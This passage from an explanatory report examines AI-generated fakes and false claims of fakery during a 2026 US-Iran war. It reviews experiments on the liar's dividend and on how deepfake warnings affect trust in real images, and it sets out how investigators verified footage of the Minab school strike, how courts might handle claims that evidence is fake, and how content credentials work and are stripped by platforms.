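Another view is that Iran gains whenever people stop believing pictures, whatever they show. *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, an opinion article in the American national security publication The Cipher Brief, argues that older propaganda tried to persuade people of particular falsehoods. It claims that Iran instead spreads so many fakes that people conclude "nothing can be known", which lets the government deny attacks abroad and killings at home without hiding every picture of them.

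Some evidence supports this. The judiciary used a fake to attack genuine evidence, and an embassy mocked the confusion. Iranian officials also speak of a "soft war", which Iran International, an outlet hostile to the government, describes as meant more to create temporary confusion or a sense of superiority than to persuade people lastingly.

The Cipher Brief article presents two false forensic analyses, the heatmaps of Niloofar Square and the analysis of the Enghelab Square photograph, as innovations in Iran's campaign, but it gives no evidence that anyone connected to Iran made either one. The real pictures suited the Iranian government, because they showed civilian victims at Niloofar Square and a crowd celebrating the new supreme leader at Enghelab Square. According to Tech Policy Press, the accusations that they were fake spread largamong the government's opponents in the diaspora. American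 conservatives also repeated the accusation about the Enghelab Square photograph.

The theory could still hold if Iran was willing to sacrifice a few useful pictures to weaken trust in all of them, but it would then be very hard to test. The rejection of any picture would count as a success for the plan, whether the picture embarrassed Iran or helped it. Better evidence would be an internal instruction to make the accusations, or a finding that state-linked accounts started them.

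Iran also seems to have wanted people to believe its own fakes, which showed American ships on fire and bases in ruins. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Tuquero that a similar fake from 2025, of a downed F-35 jet, was meant to increase public confidence in Iran's defences. Such a picture has no effect on people who think every picture is fake. The foreign minister likewise needed the world to believe his photograph of the graves in Minab.

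The Iranian government's behaviour is easier to explain as opportunism than as a plan to destroy trust in all evidence. It asked people to believe pictures that helped it and doubt those that harmed it.

### Money, state networks and unorganised disbelief

The best-documented example of a state-linked source falsely claiming that real pictures were AI-generated is an article by the news agency Tasnim about Netanyahu's café video. It suited Iran for people to think that he was dead, though Tasnim may have believed the rumour. Iran also runs covert propaganda. Researchers at Clemson University found around 60 accounts linked to the Revolutionary Guard, some of which posed as Latina women in Texas and California, according to Tuquero. The accounts switched to messages supporting the Iranian government after 28 February, but the description of the network does not mention false claims that real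 pictures were AI-generated.

According to The Signal, BBC Verify found that creators seeking views and advertising revenue made a significant share of the AI-generated war videos. Lesser saw accounts in India and Pakistan that spread false claims about the war and appeared to earn money from them. In March, X said it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for posting unlabelled AI-generated war videos, but Alimardani noted that the company had published no data on enforcement.

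These creators may have made people doubt real footage without meaning to. The same incentives could also reward false accusations, such as the widely viewed thread that called the Enghelab Square photograph fake. But no evidence shows that its author was paid or that paid creators started the other accusations described here.

Partisan disbelief explains the accusations best because it requires no central organiser and people on every side rejected pictures that helped their opponents. According to The Signal, Factnameh saw the same pattern after the June 2025 war, when people increasingly dismissed real evidence that contradicted their expectations.

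People also dismissed real images unrelated to the war as AI-generated. On 12 March, a Threads user claimed that the crowd behind Trump at a rally in Hebron, Kentucky, was AI-generated because it did not appear on the phones that audience members were holding up. Lead Stories explained in a fact-check that the phones were at a different angle and showed the white wall above the crowd. Three days later, Trump falsely claimed that the crowd in Tehran was AI-generated.

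## Did people's trust in real footage measurably fall?

Nobody appears to have measured whether the war made people trust real footage less. No published survey seems to have tested the public on real war images both before and during the fighting. Experiments show that warning people about deepfakes can make them doubt a real video straight afterwards. In recent tests, people wrongly called between 14 and 44 percent of real pictures AI-generated, but the tests used different pictures, so they can't show a change over time.

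### Opinions about trust and surveys of it

Many statements about collapsing trust are expert opinions. In Al-Monitor's *What's real anymore* (2026), Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, said the issue was less that people believe disinformation than "that they see real news and they don't trust it anymore." She may be right, but she cited no figures to support the claim.

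The closest survey asked Americans how confident they are that they can tell whether AI made a picture, video or text. Pew Research Center's *AI images blur reality of Iran war* (2026), a newsletter from March, reported that relatively few are highly confident. Pew published the underlying research in September 2025, five months before the war, so it can't show an effect of the war. It also doesn't measure trust, because someone may doubt their own ability to spot fakes and still trust a photograph published by a newspaper they respect.

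Questions about how much people trust images, or how easily someone could pass off a real photo as AI-generated, measure only people's beliefs about the problem. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) used questions of this kind in an experiment on crediting labels.

### How to separate suspicion from discernment

Even if researchers tested comparable people on equally difficult pictures before and during the war, they could confuse a loss of trust with a gain in skill. Suppose viewers look at equal numbers of real and AI-generated images, and call 60 percent of the fakes and 20 percent of the real images "AI". Months later, those figures have risen to 76 percent and 35 percent. A newspaper could truthfully report either that people had become better at catching fakes or that they had become worse at recognising real pictures.

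Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two explanations. It assumes that each image looks more or less fake to a viewer, who answers "AI" when that impression passes a personal threshold. The impressions from real images form one bell curve and those from fakes form another. Discernment, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves:

d' = z(share of fakes called "AI") − z(share of real images called "AI")

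The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1 and 16 percent into about −1. Someone who guesses at random has a d' of 0.

A second number, c, describes the viewer's threshold, or response bias:

c = −½ × [z(share of fakes called "AI") + z(share of real images called "AI")]

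A positive c means that the viewer leans towards answering "real", and a negative c means that they lean towards "AI".

| | Fakes called "AI" | Real images called "AI" | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 60% | 20% | about 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Later test | 76% | 35% | about 1.1 | −0.16 |

The viewers can tell real images from fakes as well as before, but they are now more suspicious of both. Their overall accuracy barely changes, from 70 to 70.5 percent, because the test has equal numbers of real and fake images. In a feed with 80 real images and 20 fakes, their mistakes would rise from 24 to about 33.

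### What warnings about deepfakes do

Early evidence that warnings about deepfakes can backfire comes from two online experiments in 2020, when political deepfakes were uncommon (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022, *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*). In the first, nearly 1,400 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Some people in each group also read a warning, placed above the clip, that computers can convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

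Viewers then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between the increases was not statistically significant. The warning therefore made people more suspicious without helping them tell the videos apart.

The second experiment used a real clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising in a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose. The 1,925 participants all knew his party, so the position might have surprised them. Of those who received no warning, 24 percent agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 35 percent of those who received one. The warning also made participants 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

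The participants read the warning directly above the video and answered questions soon afterwards. Ternovski and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasted. By 2026, many people had probably heard such warnings for years. The experiments can't show whether one more warning would have had little effect on them or whether repeated warnings would have made them steadily more suspicious.

A later experiment, from November 2023, found a smaller effect. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (*Echoes of Doubt*, 2025) divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. The first watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. Its example was a fake story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. The second group watched a video about using the same tools to make art, and the third watched no video.

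Everyone then saw four real and four AI-generated news items, each with a headline and a picture, and judged whether the event had happened. The odds of answering "no" were 16 percent higher in the disinformation group than in the group that saw no video. If the no-video group had rejected half the items, the disinformation group would have rejected about 54 percent. The effect did not differ significantly between real and AI-generated items.

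Another analysis of the same data makes the result less certain. Tulin and colleagues also calculated c for each person. The average was −0.22 in the disinformation group and −0.07 in the group without a video, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. The significant result came from a model of about 7,000 individual answers, which apparently treated them as independent, although each person gave eight. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so such a model can make a result look more certain than it is.

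Participants who were unfamiliar with generative AI before the study were more likely to reject news than those who knew about it. If knowledge of AI were the main cause of distrust, the opposite pattern would be more likely. But the two groups may have differed in age or education, so this doesn't show that familiarity makes people more trusting.

### How often people call real pictures AI-generated

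Li and colleagues, whose detector test is described earlier, also tested how well 192 people could tell real pictures from fakes. One group judged everyday pictures, and the other judged pictures from six kinds of event and activity, including war, disasters and politics. Both groups recognised about 80 percent of the real pictures, but the first group recognised 58 percent of the fakes and the second only 40 percent.

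At the end, the researchers asked participants which answer they leaned towards when they couldn't decide. In the group that saw everyday pictures, 70 percent said "AI", as did 89 percent of the group that saw war and disaster pictures. Li and colleagues call this a "crisis of trust", but the participants' actual answers don't fit that description. Half the pictures were AI-generated, yet the war and disaster group answered "AI" only about 30 percent of the time. Its response bias (c) was about 0.5, a clear lean towards "real".

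People may have followed the habit they described only when they were completely stuck, but that would have to be rare. For pictures that someone had printed or displayed and then scanned or photographed again, participants were somewhat or very certain of fewer than a quarter of their answers. If 70 percent of the other answers had been "AI", those alone would have made up more than half of all answers, but the actual share of "AI" answers was about a third.

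More likely, people misjudged their own behaviour. They had just spent the session looking for fakes, which may have made suspicion seem sensible. Their statement suggests they thought they ought to be suspicious, but their answers are better evidence of how they treated real pictures.

The participants also improved after a short lesson with two further examples of each kind of picture. They then recognised 56 percent of the fakes, up from 42 percent, and 82 percent of the real pictures, up from 78 percent. Their d' roughly doubled, from about 0.6 to 1.1. No comparison group took the second test without the lesson, so practice may explain some of the gain. Still, people can evidently get better at spotting fakes without rejecting more real pictures.

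Other recent tests used portraits. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people on a website and found that they called 44 percent of real photographs AI-generated, close to the rate expected from guessing. He had chosen the most convincing of several AI versions of each picture, which made the test harder than one with randomly selected fakes.

People did much better in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), averaging 85 percent accuracy. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people judged real faces and AI-generated ones from tools available in July 2025. Accuracy was lower on phones than on computers, and among phone users it fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age. Many people saw the war on a phone, so the average may overstate how accurate some of them would be.

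*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports accuracy on real and AI-generated portraits separately, so it shows how often people rejected real ones, which overall accuracy alone does not. Human viewers recognised 85.7 percent of the real portraits and 84.7 percent of the AI-generated ones, so they had almost no bias toward calling portraits real or AI-generated.

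| Pictures in the test | Fakes called "AI" | Real pictures called "AI" | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, disasters, politics and similar | 40% | 21% | 0.6 |
| Everyday scenes | 58% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Portraits, with hand-picked fakes | 52% | 44% | 0.2 |
| Portraits, 2026 comparison with AI models | 85% | 14% | 2.1 |

The d' values are calculated from the two percentages in each row. They vary so much that a change in the pictures could easily hide a change in the public or be mistaken for one. Kim and Kim note that several earlier studies of deepfakes found a bias towards accepting material as authentic. The viewers of 2026, who showed no bias either way, might therefore be a little more suspicious than people were a few years ago. This is only a possibility, because the earlier studies used different material, mostly video, and different participants.

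All these tests also asked people directly whether a picture was real. People rarely ask themselves that while scrolling through a feed, and being asked may prompt them to look for flaws. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which people who watched only authentic videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people whose set included a deepfake. When asked to pick the deepfake from five videos, 21.6 percent of participants picked correctly, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. The users who studied Netanyahu's fingers, coffee and ring probably found oddities in the same way.

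Someone who asks a chatbot instead may get a more biased answer. In the 2026 portrait test, Claude Opus 4.8 called about 68 percent of real photographs AI-generated, compared with 23 percent for the newer Claude Fable 5 and fewer than 2 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. But Llama 4 Maverick also missed most of the fakes from ChatGPT. The chatbots in Tan and colleagues' test never mislabelled a real photograph, so results from one model or set of pictures are weak evidence about another.

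### Does calling a scandal fake work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the most direct experiments on the liar's dividend. In five online experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, 15,287 American adults either read about or watched a video of embarrassing or insensitive remarks that real politicians had made. The politicians were two Democrats and two Republicans, all out of office.

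Most of the experiments then compared three responses. The politician stayed silent, called the story false and stressed how hard it is to know what is true, or called it false and blamed opponents. When denying a scandal shown on video, the politician called the video a deepfake. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

The table shows how much each denial raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues count 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

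| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Blames opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44 percent of participants who read a written report opposed the politician when the politician stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 percent when the politician denied the report. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile after a denial. For video, a denial had an effect in only one of four tests.

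Some commentators on the Iran war have extended the result to video anyway. The Cipher Brief article that accuses Iran of trying to destroy shared evidence says the research "confirmed the hypothesis". Its author acknowledges that the effect was largely limited to text, but speculates that something similar now happens with images and video because fakes have improved so much.

This is possible. Both video experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, and the one positive result came from the later experiment. By then, only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent. But that experiment also took place just after an election and used a different survey company to recruit participants, and either could explain the change. It is also only one result, and the denial that stressed uncertainty, which is closest to the claim that nobody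 can trust pictures any more, still had no significant effect on video.

The experiments did not test still photographs, which are the evidence in several of the war's main disputes, including those over the Minab graves, Niloofar Square and Enghelab Square. They tested politicians' denials of their own remarks. Nobody has tested whether an American president denying an enemy's footage would be more persuasive to Americans, or whether people who have seen a burning tanker would ignore the denial.

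It is also unclear how much of the dividend for text depends on fakes. One of the experiments compared calling a story misinformation with apologizing and with denying the story without mentioning misinformation. Calling it misinformation worked better than apologizing, but Schiff and colleagues say only that it was "at least as effective" as the simple denial. Politicians could deny stories long before deepfakes existed, so some of the gain may come from the denial itself.

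The denials didn't reduce trust in the media, which was already low. Only 23 to 33 percent of participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media. The denials' effect on belief in the scandal is less certain. In the last experiment, participants were asked whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44 percent of those who saw no denial agreed, compared with about 36 percent of those who saw one. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found mixed results or no effect on belief.

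### Real and fake recordings in Sudan

Laboratory participants have little at stake, so reactions during a real war are a useful comparison. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines comments on X about two recordings from Sudan's war between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group.

The first was an AI-generated recording that the news presenter Jonny Gould posted in March 2024. In it, the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to order attacks on civilians. Of the 106 popular comments that Mohamed analysed, 82 percent expressed distrust and 9 percent expressed trust. Distrust of the source made up 37 percent of the reasons commenters gave, and the use of AI only 10 percent.

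Much of the distrust had little to do with spotting a fake. Mohamed also counted commenters as distrustful if they believed the recording was real but rejected Gould's account of it. The 82 percent therefore includes people who were fooled by the fake, some of whom defended the orders they believed they had heard.

The second recording was real. In it, the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others discussed the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders in terms that embarrassed them. Ardol tried to benefit from the liar's dividend in July 2023 by saying that AI had made the recording, but of 105 comments, 91 percent expressed distrust of his statement and 2 percent accepted it.

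Ardol's poor reputation was one reason. But the most common reason, at 35 percent, was that people didn't think AI could have produced the recording's overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes. This was a technical judgement, whereas people relied far more on politics and the source than on technical clues when judging the fake. It was reasonable in 2023, but people will accept fewer real recordings on that basis as the technology improves.

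Popular comments are a poor sample of the public. People who believed Ardol may have stayed silent, and X's algorithm may have shown each post mainly to people with similar views. Mohamed also coded the comments by interpreting what each writer meant. The study is stronger evidence of the reasons people give in public than of how many people hold a given belief.

It also cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports about a rumour that more closely resembles the Netanyahu case. Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army claimed that the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was dead and that later videos of him were fake. Of 378 people who had heard the rumour and then seen a video of him, 53 percent believed the video was real, and 47 percent distrusted it or weren't sure. Some thought the videos showed a body double rather than an AI fake, and no earlier survey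 shows how many people would have doubted him without the rumour. Still, the survey is a rare measurement of belief in authentic footage during a war.

WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an American experiment in which participants were more likely to call authentic footage fake when it made their own party's leaders look bad. A general fall in trust would affect footage that helps either side, while partisan rejection mainly affects footage that hurts one's own side, as in many of the Iran war's disputes. A survey would need to include footage unwelcome to each side to tell the two apart.

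### What the notes on X count

The largest dataset from the war itself comes from Community Notes. Brookings found that X users had written more than 5,000 notes mentioning AI since the start of the conflict. In the preceding two months, such notes made up 7 to 8 percent of all notes, compared with 1.5 percent around the 2024 US election.

This shows that people were discussing AI more, but the count doesn't separate notes by why they mention it. A note might correctly say that a video of a burning aircraft carrier is AI-generated, or wrongly say the same of a real video, as one did about Netanyahu's outdoor video. It might also defend a real photograph by explaining that it isn't AI-generated. Brookings acknowledges that a mention doesn't prove anyone used AI.

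The search terms make the count less precise. They include "bot" and "bots", so a note about a suspected bot account could count even if nobody disputed the picture. They also include "copilot", "palm", "bard" and "claude", which are AI product names with other meanings. "Copilot" could easily appear in a note about a downed warplane. The analysis doesn't report how many irrelevant notes the search picked up.

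The increase also began before the war. Brookings describes a steady rise over two months, with surges after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and after violence involving immigration officers in Minnesota. The 5,000 notes date from the war, but some may be about other subjects. Better image generators, more fakes and greater awareness of AI could each have raised the number without any change in trust.

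X publishes the notes, so researchers could take a random sample, check the footage in each post, and sort the notes into correct warnings, false accusations and defences of real pictures. ISD did something similar for posts about Gaza. If researchers did this for several months before and after 28 February, they could see whether false accusations had grown faster than correct warnings. This would not measure the trust of people who never write notes, but it would be a much closer measure of trust than a count of words.

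### The case that the fears are overstated

Some researchers think the alarm about AI and misinformation is out of proportion. According to Tulin and colleagues, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that AI is unlikely to make disinformation much more plentiful, more convincing or better tailored to individuals. Tulin and colleagues also cite work that found people encounter misinformation less often than commonly assumed.

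The war weakens the claim about quantity, at least for major conflicts, because reporters and fact-checkers found far more viral AI fakes than in earlier wars. Research from 2025, which Tulin and colleagues also cite, had already found that AI increased the scale of some propaganda.

The claim about persuasion has stronger support. Ternovski and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found little evidence that deepfakes persuade Americans more than written falsehoods do. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), research on fake news found that exposure was concentrated among people who were already persuaded, and that it had little measured effect on opinion. Fake war videos drew hundreds of millions of views but may therefore have changed few minds.

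That doesn't settle whether the fakes harmed trust in real footage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a denial as more credible the more common people believe fakes to be. People can overestimate how common fakes are without ever believing one. Frequent news reports about fakes could lead them to do so, as could warnings like those in the experiments. If so, the sceptics' argument is a reason to worry about exaggerated warnings as well as the fakes themselves.

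No measurement shows a general collapse in trust in real footage, but people may already have been too suspicious of true reports. Pfänder and Altay's 2025 analysis of many studies, cited by Tulin and colleagues, found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

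## How can real footage be defended after it has been called fake?

The strongest defence is usually evidence from outside the disputed file, such as an early copy, a match with satellite images or a recording from another camera. Investigators gathered such evidence about the Minab school within a week of the strike. Signed records of a picture's origin could provide some of this proof sooner, but they played almost no part in this war. Platform rules and European law mostly deal with marking AI-generated pictures, which does little to defend a real photograph that someone has called fake.

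### How investigators check a video

Nilo Tabrizy, who located the Minab school on the day of the strike, describes how she did it in New Lines' *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026). She first looked for the earliest copy of a video that showed the damaged building. She ran reverse image searches on screenshots from several points in it, using Google, Bing and Yandex, and found nothing older than 28 February. An older copy would have proved that the video showed another event. Finding none is weaker evidence that it showed this one, because search engines don't cover everything online.

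She then spent about 30 minutes searching for the school along Resalat Boulevard on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap, because a source had told her that it stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base there. She matched some large trees and the outline of the building. Meanwhile, someone on Telegram had matched the same features and the pattern of the kerb to a satellite image, which helped her confirm the exact spot.

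Two other researchers, Chris Osieck and Anno Nemo, found the same coordinates. Osieck investigates war crimes and has worked with Forensic Architecture and Bellingcat, according to his New Lines profile, *Chris Osieck*. He pointed out that independent matches make the result more reliable. Tabrizy's match was not entirely independent, since she had seen the Telegram post before she finished, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

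A location match is weaker evidence than it used to be. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* explains that video generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2 can build a moving scene from a still image. A forger could start from a real photograph of a street and produce a fake that matches the map. Recordings from other cameras and satellite images taken after the event are harder to fake.

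### Establishing the time and the victims

Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 photographs and videos from the aftermath in Minab and four from the funerals. One video shows the lines of a football pitch, a volleyball net and brightly painted walls beside the damaged school. A satellite image shows the school intact at 10:23 am, and the first video of the attack appeared online at 11:47, so the strike happened between those times. Iranian officials put it at about 10:45 and Forensic Architecture at about 11:20. Both estimates fall within that period, so this evidence alone can't show which is right.

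Shadows can narrow the time further if a video shows the moment itself. An investigator can calculate the time from the length and direction of a post's shadow, which depend on the sun's position. In Minab that morning, a two-metre post would have cast a shadow about 1.6 metres long at 10:45 and 1.5 metres long at 11:20, a difference too small to measure in most videos. But the shadow would have turned from about 28 to 14 degrees west of north, and an investigator could work out its direction by comparing it with a wall that appears on a map.

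Shadows can't show the year, because the sun follows nearly the same path every February, but weather records can help identify it. Snow can also expose a false location, as it did in the photograph people used to blame the school strike on a failed Iranian missile launch.

The evidence for the graves is especially strong because some of it was recorded after the foreign minister posted his photograph on 2 March, and a forger working that day would have had to guess what it would show. Aerial pictures published the same day show at least 100 new grave sites. Satellite images show workers preparing the same plot on 1 March and rows of fresh graves there on 4 March.

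Human Rights Watch could not confirm that all 100 graves were for people killed at the school, so it also checked names. Its researchers reviewed an official list of 57 victims, at least 48 of them children, and matched some of the names to photographs, caskets and body bags. They found another 25 names in other sources.

Amnesty International examined the attack separately, using 28 videos, 30 photographs and more than 30 satellite images, and consulted an independent forensic pathologist. Later strikes were harder to check this way because of the restrictions on satellite images.

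Contacting the photographer can be the quickest check, but the war often made it impossible. Internet traffic in Iran fell by 98 percent on 28 February, and Human Rights Watch could not safely speak to witnesses or victims' families. However, Erfan Kouchari, who took the disputed photographs of Niloofar Square, answered his accusers himself.

### What the accusations cost investigators

Sam Dubberley's team at Human Rights Watch can quickly recognise obvious fakes, but fakes and public doubt still slow it down. Some of the extra work is for future trials. According to the Reuters Institute, investigators who preserve a video as evidence must now show that it was not AI-generated or manipulated, as well as where and when it was filmed.

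Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS said that her team had received an unprecedented number of requests for forensic examinations, and that friends were also asking her to check what they saw online. Neither organisation said how much time this took, and both descriptions include the work of examining actual fakes. They are good evidence of a heavier workload, but they don't show how much of it false accusations caused.

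Verifying footage also takes longer than calling it fake. Opposition accounts called the graves photograph AI-generated as soon as it appeared, while Human Rights Watch published its analysis five days later. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a denial needs only "an interval of doubt" to succeed, because people form their view of an event before the verification arrives. There was such an interval in Minab, but it is harder to say whether it fixed people's opinions, because nobody measured them.

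### What a claim of fakery can do in court

A court can't ignore a claim that footage is fake as easily as an investigator can ignore one on X. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines how such claims might work at the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. Dashti uses "synthetic doubt" to mean a party asking the judges to reject, discount or test a recording because it might be AI-generated.

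The objection can help a defendant even if the judges never believe it. It may delay the trial, force the other side to pay for experts, or reduce the weight that judges give a recording. A general objection takes almost no effort to make, while answering it may require the original file, platform records and laboratory analysis. But a court that ignored objections until someone proved the recording was fake would be unfair to a poor defendant with good reason to doubt it.

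Dashti proposes three stages. In the first, the party offering a video explains where it came from, how investigators preserved it and what supports it. The more important the video is to the case, the more support it needs.

The objector must then give a specific reason for doubt, such as inconsistent metadata, an unexplained edit, visible anomalies, or evidence that the same source has spread manipulated material. It would not be enough to say that AI exists or that videos can be deepfaked, or to cite a missing content credential or an unsupported screenshot of a detector's score.

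If the reason is specific enough, the judges choose a proportionate response, such as ordering disclosure of the original, hearing an expert or giving the video less weight. They would exclude the video only in exceptional cases.

The second stage can't demand much, because the court's statute forbids making an accused person disprove the evidence. Dashti argues that giving a reason is different from proving one. He compares this requirement to the existing rule that a defendant must give notice of an alibi but need not prove innocence. The judges should also ask for less when the other side holds the original file.

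Donald Trump's remark that images from Minab might be AI-generated would fail this test because he gave no reason. An objection to the missile fragments shown by Iran's state broadcaster might pass, since the broadcaster had aired fake pictures of downed jets the year before. The judges would then look at the other evidence that an American missile hit the compound.

Visible anomalies are the weak point. Viewers claimed to find them in several real videos of Benjamin Netanyahu, so a determined lawyer could probably find one in most war footage. The proposal reduces this problem by letting judges match their response to the case. If other evidence already supports a video, they may only need to consider how much weight the video deserves.

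No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind, so nobody knows whether judges would adopt the test.

### How content credentials work

Content credentials are meant to record a picture's origin before anyone disputes it. They follow C2PA, a technical standard named after its publisher, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

The process can start when someone takes a picture with a compatible camera. The camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and stores it in a record called a manifest, along with details such as the time and the device. The camera then signs the manifest with a secret digital key.

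Compatible editing software adds a new signed record of any changes to the picture, such as cropping or brightening. It can also record that an AI tool generated all or part of the picture.

A website or checking tool later recalculates the hash and tests the signatures. If they match, it can show viewers the recorded history. If not, someone has changed the file or its record since the last signature, though the change may be innocent.

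Kouchari could have defended his real photograph better with a signed original and a record of his edits than with the compressed comparison he posted on Instagram. Viewers could have seen that the heavily processed picture came from a camera file, and how the software had changed it.

Dashti explains that a valid credential shows that nobody has altered the signed statements, but not that the signer was honest or that the event happened as presented. A camera could also sign a photograph of a screen displaying an AI fake. Even with a credential, investigators would still have needed to match the Minab graves to the cemetery.

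### Why they played almost no part in this war

Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that provenance, a verifiable record of a picture's origin, "isn't yet a factor" in information about the Iran war. She said most phones don't sign pictures when they take them, most AI models don't record that they made an image, and most platforms don't show provenance information to users. Any one of these gaps can leave a viewer with no record to check.

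AI companies have made some progress since then. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested ten popular image and video generators in September. Fifteen of the 17 files they made contained some machine-readable marker of AI, and six of the ten tools added content credentials. These markers make some fakes easier to identify, but they don't give proof of origin to someone whose phone doesn't sign photographs.

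### Platforms remove the data

Credentials also have to stay in a file after it is uploaded. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted their 17 files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and eight of the files on YouTube. After 24 hours, they noted which posts had received an automatic AI label and then downloaded the files they could.

| Platform | Uploads labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
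| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

The platforms had removed most of the original signals, though OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still recognise their own companies' marks. TikTok consistently added credentials recording its own AI labels. The test used only AI-generated files, so it doesn't measure how often platforms remove credentials added by cameras. But a platform that discards a file's metadata would probably discard a camera's credentials too.

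Alimardani and Rigot want platforms to preserve the data by default, but photo agencies could act without waiting for the platforms. Tech Policy Press suggests that agencies adopt basic requirements for content credentials. An agency that kept the signed file could publish it during a dispute, even if every copy on social media had lost its record.

This would help professional photographers most, because someone who films a strike on a phone and posts the video anonymously has no news agency to keep the original.

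### Unsigned footage may look suspect

If credentials become common, viewers may start to treat their absence as a sign of fakery. That would be unfair to most witnesses in Iran, and to anyone whose footage is older than the technology. Dashti argues that courts should normally treat a missing credential as neutral. Its absence would matter only if the picture should have had one, or if there were evidence that someone had removed it.

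Judges can follow such a rule, but social media users don't have to. Research on AI labels suggests that people do draw conclusions from a missing label, though it makes them more trusting rather than less. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study in which labels on AI-generated images made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images. People might react differently to a missing camera credential, but in either case they would be reading too much into the absence.

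### Identifying data can endanger witnesses

The time and location that help an investigator verify a video can also help the police find the person who filmed it. Iranian guards were already searching phones for pictures of the protests in January, and a camera that always attached this information could add to the danger.

Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses record and encrypt evidence and control the identifying data attached to it. A witness could then give the full record to a trusted investigator and publish a version without the identifying data. A useful record doesn't need the photographer's name, because investigators mostly match the time and place.

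The public can check less when a witness withholds more. An app also can't help someone who is too afraid to film, or whose phone the police confiscate before they can send the evidence. Alimardani and Rigot therefore also recommend messaging apps such as Briar that keep working when the state cuts the network, and archives with copies in several places.

### An experiment with credited AI images

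In November 2026, *Unspectacular Feed* tested a different approach, in which people who post pictures explain how they used AI. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab built a social media feed where creators could state the AI technique and its purpose, attach the source image and mark the altered areas. Viewers could read this information and blur the marked areas. An AI detector also checked each picture.

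The researchers recruited 15 creators and 15 viewers in the United States and used posts about the US-Iran conflict. Each creator played a magazine editor and published three pictures: an AI-generated airstrike, a radar site of uncertain origin and an AI-enhanced picture of graves. Each viewer explored nine posts, three with AI-generated images, three with partly AI-edited images and three with original images. Viewers then rated an example of each type from 1 to 5.

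| Example | Average credibility | Average likelihood of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Partly AI-edited | 2.33 | 1.73 |
| Original image | 4.27 | 3.40 |

All 15 viewers found the original more credible than the fully generated example. This is encouraging, but the examples also showed different things, and no group saw the same pictures without the labels, so the viewers might have trusted the original just as much in an ordinary feed.

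In 26 of 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the creator's disclosure but had little trust in the image. That makes sense when the disclosure honestly labels a fake. But the disclosure for the enhanced picture of the graves also made one viewer trust the post a little less, because the editing seemed unnecessary. Honest disclosure may therefore make a real photograph somewhat less credible if its editor used AI.

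The disclosures weren't always accurate. One creator chose "audio cleanup" for all three pictures, which had no sound. Nine creators attached a supposed source image for the radar picture, although the researchers had not supplied one. These creators probably weren't trying to deceive anyone, and a propagandist could submit much more misleading disclosures.

The study also didn't test how viewers would react if the detector wrongly flagged a real photograph as AI-generated, which is the problem at the centre of this war's disputes. The researchers used only AI-generated images that their detector had flagged correctly. One viewer asked what would happen if a real photograph were flagged, and the researchers acknowledge that their prototype does not adequately protect people from the harm of mistaken flags.

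### What X's rules protect

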